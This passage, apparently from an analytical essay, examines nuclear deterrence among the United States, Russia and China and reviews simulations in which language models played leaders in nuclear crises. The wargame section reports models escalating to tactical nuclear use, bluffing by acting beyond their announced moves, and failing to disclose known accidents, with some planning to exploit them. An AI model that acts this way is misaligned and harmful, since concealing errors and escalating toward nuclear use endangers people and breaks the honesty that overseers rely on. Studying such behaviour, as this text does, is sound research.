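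The outcome gives some reason to doubt that a fake recording would cause escalation. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that both sides took steps to avoid escalation, even though India had attacked air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. A recording on social media would also have to fool intelligence staff who have other sources. A fake planted in the data used for a warning assessment would be more dangerous, but much harder to arrange.

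Neither Russia nor China would gain much from provoking a nuclear war between the other two powers. The provoker would also suffer from the fallout and economic collapse, and would face retaliation if the victim worked out who was responsible. Smaller deceptions are more plausible. If the United States and China were fighting a conventional war, Russia might try to prolong it by passing China a forged or selectively edited warning of the next American strike. Russia would be gambling that the war stayed conventional, without knowing any better than anyone else how the American and Chinese command systems would react.

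### Do three powers deter each other less well?

The risks discussed so far come from mistakes and deception. There is also an older dispute about whether three nuclear powers have stronger reasons than two to attack deliberately. The answer depends partly on the size of their arsenals.

Calling the United States, Russia and China nuclear "peers" is a forecast, because China still has far fewer warheads than the other two. In January 2026 Russia had about 4,400 warheads available for use, according to Kristensen and Korda, and the United States had about 3,700. China had about 620, roughly a sixth of the American number. The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, which uses the same SIPRI figures, reports that the American and Russian totals each include more than 1,700 warheads deployed with missiles and bombers. China already had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles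 than either country, but even 1,000 warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of either's present stockpile.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the two main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the US arsenal was too small given the build-up by China, which had never signed the treaty. Outsiders no longer have the official figures that the two governments declared under the treaty, so they have to rely on estimates.

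In the Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age*, the American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich makes the best-known case that three nuclear powers are inherently less stable than two. He compares them to three bodies in space, whose movements have no general solution, although the motion of two is easy to predict. The three-body problem becomes manageable if one body is tiny, which fits the past quite well, since Washington and Moscow could largely ignore China's arsenal while it was small. Otherwise the comparison proves little, because governments, unlike planets, fear each other and can act to avoid a conflict.

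Krepinevich's argument about parity is stronger. During the Cold War, each superpower could match the other's arsenal, but three countries cannot each match the other two combined. If the United States had as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia had as many as the United States and China together, China would have to have none. Krepinevich expects that trying to reach this kind of parity would lead to an arms race with no end.

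Krepinevich makes a similar argument about retaliation. In 1964 Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, estimated that 400 surviving weapons could destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, which he thought enough to deter an attack. If each of the three powers had 1,550 warheads and 400 American ones survived a surprise Chinese attack, firing them all at China would leave the United States with none to deter Russia. It would therefore need 800 surviving warheads, and arguably an arsenal twice as large to begin with. Krepinevich calls this an illustration and accepts that submarines, which are hard to find at sea, might provide the reserve needed to deter Russia.

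*America's Strategic Posture* (2023), the report of the congressional Strategic Posture Commission, brought similar worries into official debate. It warned that the United States would soon face two countries with nuclear arsenals on a par with its own, and that Russia and China might attack together or one might take advantage of an American war with the other. The United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded, describes this as an unlikely scenario with severe consequences. Greg Weaver, writing for the Atlantic Council, concluded that deterring both countries at once might require more deployed warheads than New START allowed.

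A week before the commission reported, *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*, by Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter (2023), argued against earlier calls for a larger arsenal. It begins with a speech in which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States did not need to outnumber its two competitors combined. Two months later, Glaser set out the reasoning in more detail in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory and Current Nuclear Strategy Policy Issues* (Glaser, 2023), tracing the demand for more warheads to the American practice of aiming at the other side's nuclear weapons. A planner who does that needs more warheads whenever a rival builds more silos, and Krepinevich himself says that each silo takes at least two. If the aim is only to be able to destroy the attacker's country in return, the number of enemy silos hardly matters.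 Whether there are two nuclear powers or three, a leader whose country faces destruction gains nothing from having more warheads left over than an enemy.

Supporters of aiming at nuclear forces answer that a weapon destroyed on the ground cannot kill Americans, and that threatening cities is immoral and illegal. Glaser concedes the legal point but thinks his strategy makes nuclear war less likely. Acton avoids much of this difficulty by proposing to aim at conventional forces and war industry, and argues that the present American arsenal could do unacceptable damage to Russia and China at once.

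Glaser and Acton have the stronger argument on numbers. The requirement for 800 surviving weapons rests on a standard from 1964 and assumes a Chinese arsenal that China does not have. But Krepinevich also makes a fair point about fear in a crisis, which a secure reserve only partly addresses. He borrows Thomas Schelling's picture of two gunfighters, each afraid of being "a poor second for not going first", and adds another armed man who is watching. A government that expects a Chinese attack must consider how exposed it would be to Russian threats afterwards, even if it could still destroy both countries. This gives it another reason to launch vulnerable missiles on warning instead of waiting for impact. Planning software that scored options by the forces left to deter Russia would also tend to favour early launch.

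Both camps agree that a crisis becomes more dangerous when a country thinks it may lose its nuclear forces. If all three countries' forces could clearly survive an attack, a third power would add little to the temptation to strike first. It would still add false alarms, misdirected alerts and doubtful attributions, because these don't depend on the number of warheads.

### When a third power calms a crisis

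A third nuclear power can also give the other two a reason to hold back. If China attacked the United States, it would use up part of its arsenal and be weaker against Russia. Krepinevich compares this to three scorpions in a bottle, where the winner of the first fight may fall victim to the third scorpion. He doesn't think this creates stability, because a government that expects to be attacked anyway will still want to strike first. His objection applies only once a leader is convinced that an attack is coming. In the days or weeks before that, while leaders are still deciding whether to start a conflict, the presence of a strong bystander should make any of the three more cautious.

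A bystander can also refuse to react. In the model, a country with a reaction strength of zero drops out of every loop and leaves the other two with the higher threshold they had without it. Such restraint takes some discipline, because a government that sees both neighbours going on alert will want to protect its own forces.

A third nuclear power can also warn the other two against escalating. In September 1969, when a Soviet attack on China seemed possible, the United States had an interest in preventing war. Elliot Richardson, the second-ranking official in the US State Department, said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel grew into a major war. The Soviet Union did not attack, and it opened talks with China the following month. The statement may have made little difference, because Moscow had other good reasons for restraint, such as the size of China's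 army.

A third power's most useful contribution could be independent warning. In the earlier illustration, a single alarm during a crisis meant a 50% chance of a real attack. If a third country with equally good and fully independent sensors truthfully reported that it saw nothing, the chance would fall to about 1%. But the report is worthless if that country would say the same thing whether or not missiles were coming. A rival has reasons to lie, and a country at war with China would find it hard to believe Russia. The third country could make its report more credible by sharing raw sensor data, but this would also reveal its sensors' quality and blind spots.

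Russia and China have taken some steps towards cooperating on missile warning. Vladimir Putin said in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build a system to detect missile attacks, and Russian newspapers reported that Vympel, a Moscow company, was writing software for it. Acton also describes Russia as assisting China with early-warning technology. Almost nothing is public about what Russia supplied or whether China uses it, and there is no public evidence that the two countries exchange live warning data.

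Whether this makes their errors less independent depends on what they share. Sharing advice on where to put radars would hardly matter. If both countries used the same software to tell missiles from satellites and debris, the same unusual object might fool both, and Beijing could mistake a second false alarm in Moscow for confirmation. China has its own satellites and radars, which would limit the overlap in their errors but not remove it. Even a small overlap would make a second alarm much weaker evidence, as in the earlier arithmetic.

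A live data link between Russia and China would show one country's false alarm on the other's screens, even if no bombers took off and no launchers left their bases. It would also connect the two countries in the reaction model and lower the threshold for a spiral. But American missiles flying to China across Siberia would probably come within range of Russian radars before Chinese ones. Chinese officers could then use the Russian data to check a satellite alarm against radar several minutes sooner, as long as they trusted Russia to share all of its data.

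## What AI models have done in simulated nuclear crises

In RAND's 2020 wargame, people made the decisions and the machines existed only in the scenario. Researchers have since run simulations in which language models make the decisions and respond to each other over many turns. These simulations more closely resemble a confrontation between AI command systems, but they use commercial chat models rather than software from any real command network.

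### Eight nations run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations named after colours, with goals loosely based on those of real countries. In each simulation, a single language model played all eight nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. Every turn, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and could message the others. A separate model then summarised the consequences. The team tested five models, each in ten simulations from a neutral start, ten after an invasion and ten after a cyberattack.

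All five models escalated early. Their average escalation scores were higher at the end than at the start in every condition, though most of the increases were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict these jumps. The simulated nations also kept building up their armed forces, even when nobody had attacked them.

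GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack. In the neutral scenario, 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear attacks. Each simulation contained hundreds of actions, so it averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation.

The team also tested GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks, or roughly 20 per simulation. It once justified an attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." Confusion may explain part of the difference from the finished GPT-4, since the base model is worse at following instructions and the team had to give it less of the game's history. But the difference still suggests that much of a model's restraint comes from later training, which a developer could strengthen or remove.

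This experiment can't show whether a third power makes a crisis worse, because it always had eight AI-run nations. It also didn't test how different AI systems interact, because the same model played every nation.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to a later review by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

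### Payne's 21 games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the fullest simulation of a nuclear crisis between AI models. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

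Payne modelled the two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology, more warheads and a cautious young president. The other has a much larger army and a premier who likes taking risks.

On each turn a model first assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an action, which Payne calls the signal, and separately chose the action it would take. The action could differ from the signal, so a model could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time and saw each other's choices only afterwards.

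The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The other 22 ranged from returning to the pre-crisis lines, through protests, conventional war and nuclear threats, to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a number that the models could not see. Nuclear signalling began at 125, the first use of a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon was 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1000. After each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a five-point lead in territory won the game.

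| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threats against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

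No model chose any of the eight actions that gave ground. The mildest action any model took was to return to the pre-crisis lines, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Models de-escalated by fighting less hard, without conceding anything. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. The rules partly explain it, because a side that conceded would usually lose territory, and the scoring did not reward a settlement.

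The models discussed the first use of a nuclear weapon as one more way to put pressure on the rival, and did not treat it as a special moral boundary. Payne told Axios that they were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). The models were much more reluctant to start an all-out nuclear war.

### What the 95% figure means

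The number most often quoted from the study is 95%. Payne's paper gives it as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, and also as the share that "saw tactical nuclear use". King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* repeated the second figure, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gave it as 20 of 21 games, so the press did not confuse signalling with use. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself and neither side went beyond signalling.

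Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical nuclear use at about 75%, rather than 95%. The two figures are compatible because the 95% is the share of games in which either side crossed the threshold. The 75% is close to the average of the three models' own rates, which count each side separately.

The 95% figure probably overstates nuclear use somewhat, because it covers every action numbered 450 or above, and two of those, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities, not strikes. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these came in three separate games and nobody used a weapon later in any of them, nuclear weapons would still have been used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. The count also appears to include moves that the simulation escalated by accident.

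Payne (2026) wrote in *Shall we play a game?*, a short summary of his full paper, that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after tactical nuclear use. But in the full paper, the 25% applies to all 268 nuclear-level moves that had a following turn, including those that were only signals. For moves at the level of tactical use or above, the paper gives 18% in the main text and 14% in an appendix. The appendix figure is 4 cases out of 28, too few to rely on heavily.

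### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side ahead at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest action was typically to move tactical nuclear weapons forward, which is 175 on the escalation scale. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time, its typical peak rose to 900, and it won six of eight games. Its rivals were often unprepared. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the turn when GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one.

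Payne acknowledges that these games differed in more than the deadline. In one scenario with a deadline, the model reads that the enemy is about to strike and that survival requires "decisive nuclear action". In another, it reads that it must consider all options when its regime faces destruction. A model that uses nuclear weapons after reading such a briefing may just be following it.

The best evidence that the deadline mattered comes from a contest over rare minerals. Its briefing doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but the side holding more territory on turn 15 takes everything. GPT-5.2 played this scenario twice, using nuclear weapons and winning both times. In one game, it wrote that it was behind and "there is no future turn to recover".

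That remark also points to an artificial feature of the game. On the last turn, a player can use nuclear weapons knowing that its rival will have no later turn in which to retaliate, whereas leaders in a real war can expect retaliation after any deadline. GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons at the last moment may therefore be partly a product of the rules. Its reaction to time pressure is still worrying, because real leaders also face deadlines, such as having to launch missiles before incoming warheads destroy them.

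### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne built accidents into the game. Any action at the level of nuclear signalling or above had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of going wrong, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident raised the action by one to three steps. The side that suffered it learned that the move was unintended, but its rival saw only the more aggressive move. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

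GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because this rule escalated a less severe choice. In one game it chose a final warning, one step below all-out war. In the other it chose several tactical strikes, which it called "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident raised them by three steps. Some of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war, but the main text makes clear that it did not. Gemini did choose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of the scenario that warned of an enemy first strike, so Live Science was wrong to report that no model had started one voluntarily.

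The accident rule comes closest in these experiments to testing how an error spreads from one side to the other. The instructions prompted each model to consider using its public statement to tell its rival that a move had been unintended, but no model ever did. Some instead planned to exploit the accident to appear reckless to the rival.

The rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. After one accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed a "consistent escalation bias". This was a reasonable mistake, because Claude often deliberately went further than it had announced, including in 70% of its moves between levels 200 and 500. That made its real accidents very hard to recognise.

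Governments might behave better, since a leader whose forces had fired by mistake would have a strong reason to say so at once and could offer evidence. Only three of Payne's games were free of accidents, which is too few to tell how much the accidents added to escalation. But the results show that a model may not disclose an error it knows about, even when prompted to think about it.

### Why restraint did not calm the other side

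In the simple model of two countries reacting to each other's alerts, a restrained country can offset a more reactive one. But in Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 responded weakly to its opponents' escalation, and they escalated further because they had learned that doing so was safe. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games.

In the reaction model, escalation is a response to a rival's moves, but Claude also escalated to gain territory. Restraint can reassure a rival that is afraid of being attacked, but it may encourage one that is looking for an advantage. The scoring exaggerated this second motive, since it automatically rewarded whoever escalated further. But governments in a real war also want to win, so a country can't count on its own restraint to stop a spiral of escalation.

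The result depended heavily on which models were playing. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted the full 40 turns without nuclear use. Claude's game against itself ended in seven turns and Gemini's in nine.

### The same questions, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Experts at CSIS wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in all.

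Each answer was a single choice from a list, with no opponent and no next turn. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The share of answers choosing one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

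This seems to conflict with Payne's games, where nuclear use was normal. Part of the explanation is that a crisis involves many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be about 47%. A rate that seems low for one answer can therefore be dangerous over a whole crisis. The rest of the difference probably comes from Payne's scoring and briefings, and from facing an opponent that also escalates.

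Given the same escalation prompt five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Even a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44% of the time, so the models were less erratic than the 43% figure suggests. It is more troubling that in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might change the answer from non-nuclear to nuclear.

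Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios. It chose no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%.

The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added sentences did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, the lowest rate of the nine nuclear-armed states. The added sentences raised a model's rate by at most eight percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be sensible, because their nuclear doctrines differ. For example, a quarter of a sample of answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. But if the networks used such models to predict one another, part of each forecast would depend on what the model had learned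 about the country's reputation.

### How much the simulations can tell us

Chat models are not command systems, so the 86% and 23% figures are not forecasts of what a real command network would do. There is no public evidence that any of the three countries lets a chat model choose between war and peace. A military system would also have its own instructions, data and limits, and Jensen and colleagues say that each such system needs its own tests.

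The objection is weaker for models used in decision support. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini all have Pentagon contracts, and American staff have used Claude through the Maven targeting platform. All these experiments found large differences between models given the same task. A government that had tested one model would therefore know little about how another would behave, including the one its rival uses for advice.

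The criticism that the scenarios invite escalation is largely right about Payne's games, whose briefings stress the danger of looking weak and whose rules reward the more aggressive side. It is less convincing for Rivera's neutral scenario, though even there the nations had conflicting goals. Models in the benchmark could always choose not to escalate, and they very rarely recommended nuclear use, so the high rates in Payne's games are probably due in good part to their design. But the design cannot explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved so differently, since every player faced the same pressure to escalate. Briefings in a real crisis would also be alarming, so it is useful to know how models respond to them.

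Games also have no real stakes. People who play them know nobody will die, so they may take risks that a frightened leader would not. The lack of stakes matters less for software, which has nothing to lose in a real war either, and Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences. A bigger limitation is that the experiments include no leader or officer who could reject a model's recommendation, so they can't show how often bad advice would become an order. Only the study by Lamparth and colleagues compared the models with people doing the same task, and it left out nuclear weapons.

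The samples are also small. Each model made only 14 appearances in Payne's games, so the difference between Claude's 86% and Gemini's 79% is a single appearance. GPT-5.2's change, from one of six appearances without deadlines to all eight with them, is harder to attribute to chance. The benchmark has far more answers, but they rest on 76 escalation scenarios by two authors, and repeating the questions doesn't make those scenarios more representative. All these results also apply to particular versions of models, which developers replace within months.

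GPT-5.2 behaved differently in open-ended games than in games with deadlines, and that finding is more reliable than any single percentage. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it the safest of Payne's three models, and would have badly misjudged its behavior under deadlines. Military buyers who test a system only in calm conditions could make the same mistake.

These experiments offer almost no evidence on two parts of Klare's scenario. They don't test whether machines could act too fast for humans to intervene, because the games moved in fixed rounds regardless of how quickly the models chose, and no one was trying to intervene. They also don't test how three different AI systems would react to one another, because Payne's games had two players each and all eight nations in Rivera's ran on the same model. Payne lists crises with more than two parties among the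 topics for future study, and says some of the follow-up work is already under way.

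## Is the interaction predictable enough to deter?

Klare's scenario ends with the claim that nobody can predict a war between AI command networks well enough to deter or manage it. Deterrence requires some prediction, because a government holds back from an attack only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. But a government can predict some things about command networks well and others very poorly.

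### Two tested programs, two outcomes

An engineer can try to predict a single system's output, such as whether a program will classify a given radar track as a missile, and estimate how often the system is wrong. Those predictions and estimates don't cover what several systems will do once they respond to one another.

Suppose countries A and B each use a program that sets the country's alert level, from 0 to 10, based on the rival's. If the rival's level is below a threshold, the program sets its own country's level one lower than the rival's, and otherwise one higher. Each government has tested its own program thousands of times and knows exactly how it will respond to any input. Both know that about 1 in 1,000 of their sensor reports is wrong.

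A's threshold is 3, and B's is secret. A raises its alert level to 3 for an exercise. If B's threshold is 5, B goes to 2, A responds with 1, B goes to 0 and the crisis ends. If B's threshold is 3, B goes to 4, A to 5, B to 6, and after seven responses B is at 10. In both cases, the sensors make no mistakes and both programs work as designed. A's officials could predict their own program perfectly and still not know which outcome they would get.

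Suppose a spy tells A that B's threshold is also 3. An exercise at level 2 should then end without escalation, with B at 1 and A at 0. If B's sensors misread the 2 as a 3, B will go to 4 and the climb will start, but A can put the chance of that at no more than about 1 in 1,000. Economists often call a danger with known odds a risk and one with unknown odds an uncertainty. The spy's information has turned an uncertainty into a risk, which a government can weigh against what it hopes to gain.

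Real decision-support software is less consistent than this. Language models asked the same escalation question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, so even a single system's output can be hard to predict. But A would still have to guess B's threshold if each system were perfectly consistent.

### The argument against foresight

The case that AI undermines deterrence runs roughly as follows:

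1. Deterrence requires a state to foresee roughly how its rival will respond to an attack.
2. The response would come partly from opaque systems with almost no data on nuclear war.
3. Rivals hide these systems from each other, so nobody can test beforehand how they will interact.
4. Therefore no state can foresee the response.

The first premise is much stronger for limited attacks, such as jamming a satellite or bombing a command post that may also handle missile warnings, than for attacks on cities. A Chinese leader who thinks that attacking American cities would probably end with Chinese cities in ruins has reason enough not to do it, whichever missiles the Americans would use and whatever software helped to choose them. A leader considering a limited attack needs some idea of which attacks would bring a nuclear response. He also needs to expect that holding back will make the rival's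 network less likely to escalate, since otherwise he gains nothing by it.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise's claim that data is scarce. Johnson adds that operators would struggle to explain why a warning model gave a particular warning. He also expects machines to be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a leader might send an extra aircraft carrier to show resolve while looking for a way out of the crisis, and software that looks for preparations to attack might detect only the carrier.

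The Soviet Union had an early version of this problem. It developed a computer program, which Johnson calls VRYAN, to warn its leaders if the United States was about to strike first. The data officials fed into it were often biased, and the results made the Kremlin more afraid.

The usual objection to the second premise is that leaders will decide on the response themselves. AI Frontiers adds that they would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, and cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The study is decent evidence of what the military buys openly, but a secret nuclear project is the kind least likely to appear in a published request. The premise also requires only that the response come "partly" from such systems, and AI that merely informs a leader can still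 make the leader's response harder to foresee.

The third premise is Scharre's point about secret software, and AI Frontiers likewise predicts that opposing systems will interact for the first time in a live crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing ways of assessing its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

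But rivals learn something about each other's systems in peacetime. Their aircraft intercept each other, they probe each other's computers, and each records how the other's radars respond to an exercise. Spies may steal the software itself. If a rival uses a commercial language model, anyone can buy access and test it.

Such tests could easily mislead. Armed forces already build radars with wartime settings that they leave switched off in peacetime so that rivals cannot record them, and they could do the same with AI. A system can also change its behaviour under pressure without anyone intending it, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games when it faced a deadline. And if American engineers thought that China and Russia might each be using any of ten versions of their software, they would have to test against 100 combinations.

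Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too sweeping. The premises support only the claim that a state cannot reliably tell which limited attacks its rival's network would treat as the start of a nuclear attack. A government that cannot foresee each step of an interaction may still foresee some things about where it leads, because ships take days to cross an ocean and every leader wants to survive. The United States and the Soviet Union never tested how their alert systems would interact in a war, yet they avoided war with each other for four decades. That record could owe something to luck, so it doesn't prove that they could foresee each other's responses, but it counts against the idea that deterrence collapses as soon as an interaction becomes impossible to test.

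### People are opaque too

Human leaders are also opaque, and none of them has experienced nuclear war against a nuclear-armed enemy. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, when the first ones had already arrived. At one point during the war in Ukraine, the agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed, according to a New York Times report cited in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). Vladimir Putin had by then led Russia for more than two decades, but the agencies still could not predict with any confidence what he would do.

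AI might be more predictable than a frightened leader. Johnson accepts that it could avoid some human failings, such as groupthink and a reluctance to abandon a failing policy. A program's owner can also run it through a simulated crisis a million times, which is impossible with a human leader.

Deterrence depends on what the rival expects, and the rival cannot run the other side's AI program to see how it would act. It can partly predict a human leader by studying what he has said and done over many years and by assuming that he wants to stay alive. A leader also usually stays in office longer than a developer keeps a model in service, so knowledge about him takes longer to go out of date. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne's argument that a program built to treat every leader as a rational actor might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that the American and Soviet officials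 avoided.

Rivals' responses to each other were already very hard to predict before AI. AI makes them even harder to predict, and how much harder depends on how far the people in charge rely on it.

### Whether surprise is built in

Some sociologists would say that no amount of testing could make such systems predictable. After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies have what Perrow called interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly, or with so little slack, that nobody has time to interrupt. He called these accidents "normal"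 because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley reached a more hopeful view by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few disasters. On an aircraft carrier, for example, crews land jets on a moving deck at night. They manage it through constant practice and overlapping checks, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing that looks unsafe.

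Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear forces. The absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found a long series of incidents that had come closer to disaster than the official record suggested. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar station in New Jersey were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a harmless satellite came over the horizon. Nobody had planned for both at once, and the confused operators reported that a real missile was heading for Florida. Officers learned that the report was false when nothing exploded.

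A safeguard can also add to the danger. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so its crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact with the station meant a Soviet attack or a technical fault. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Sagan pointed out that a crash at the station itself could have cut off contact with both the radar and the bomber, which would have looked very much like an attack. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better.

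His critics can reply that none of these incidents led to a war. Near misses can support either theory, since Perrow's followers will count them as near failures and the Berkeley group's followers will count them as errors the system caught. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, has argued that complexity and coupling are too loosely defined to measure, and that most industrial disasters have more ordinary causes. Perrow's theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, which a government would want to know when deciding whether to trust deterrence.

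High-reliability theory gives less reason for confidence in several interacting command networks than in one. Carrier crews get better because they land aircraft thousands of times and learn from each mistake, and because everyone on the ship wants the landing to succeed. Nobody has practised a nuclear crisis between three AI-enabled networks, and each of the three militaries would be trying to deceive the others. Even if the Berkeley group is right about the American network, we can infer little from its findings about how that network would interact with China's.

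Perrow's theory applies best to missile defence and electronic warfare, because ships and troops move more slowly, which leaves too much slack for tight coupling.

### Fog that protects weapons

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI could just as well thicken the fog of war as make war more transparent. Many people expect more transparency, and fear that AI will find the submarines and mobile missiles that each country relies on for retaliation. But the side hiding its missiles can use AI too, for instance to plan decoys and false signals meant to fool the other side's software. An attacker who cannot tell real launchers from fake ones cannot be confident of destroying them all, which gives him a reason not to try.

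Some evidence suggests that militaries are thinking this way. Recent Chinese wargames have included practice in deceiving an opponent's AI, according to AI Frontiers. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to find hidden nuclear forces, even by an attacker whose AI was far more intelligent than people.

Geist's argument is persuasive about the location of weapons, because uncertainty about where they are makes a surprise attack less attractive. The same deception techniques are much less welcome if they leave a government unsure whether an attack has begun. Many fake launchers might protect China's real ones, but American software could also classify them as a mass dispersal before a strike. The benefit also disappears if the government using the deception doubts that it works and launches on warning anyway.

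### The threat that leaves something to chance

The most important objection to Klare's argument is that unpredictability may itself deter. Thomas Schelling made this case in the same book as his story about the burglar. He was trying to explain how a nuclear threat could deter a limited attack when carrying it out would be suicidal. An enemy won't believe a leader who threatens to deliberately start a nuclear war over a small piece of territory, but may well believe that a confrontation could escalate into a nuclear war that nobody chose.

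Schelling described a threat that leaves something to chance. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper, rather than the edge of a cliff. A climber who moves further down the slope may slip despite his efforts and drag down the person roped to him. On this view, three command networks that might react unpredictably make the slope more slippery, and all three governments should stay well away from it.

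In Schelling's ideal version, a country sets up a box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day until the enemy gives way, and each spin has a small chance of starting an all-out war. A daily chance of 1% adds up to about 26% over 30 days, so an enemy who might accept the danger for a day or two has a strong reason to give way before a month has passed.

The box deters because both sides know the odds, its owner chose them, and the enemy can stop the wheel by complying. A confrontation between AI-enabled networks may have none of these features.

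A leader doesn't need to know the exact risk of nuclear war to be deterred by it, at least at first. Suppose he would accept at most a 5% risk to win a territorial dispute, and thinks the real risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is 10%, so he should be deterred just as he would be by a known risk of 10%.

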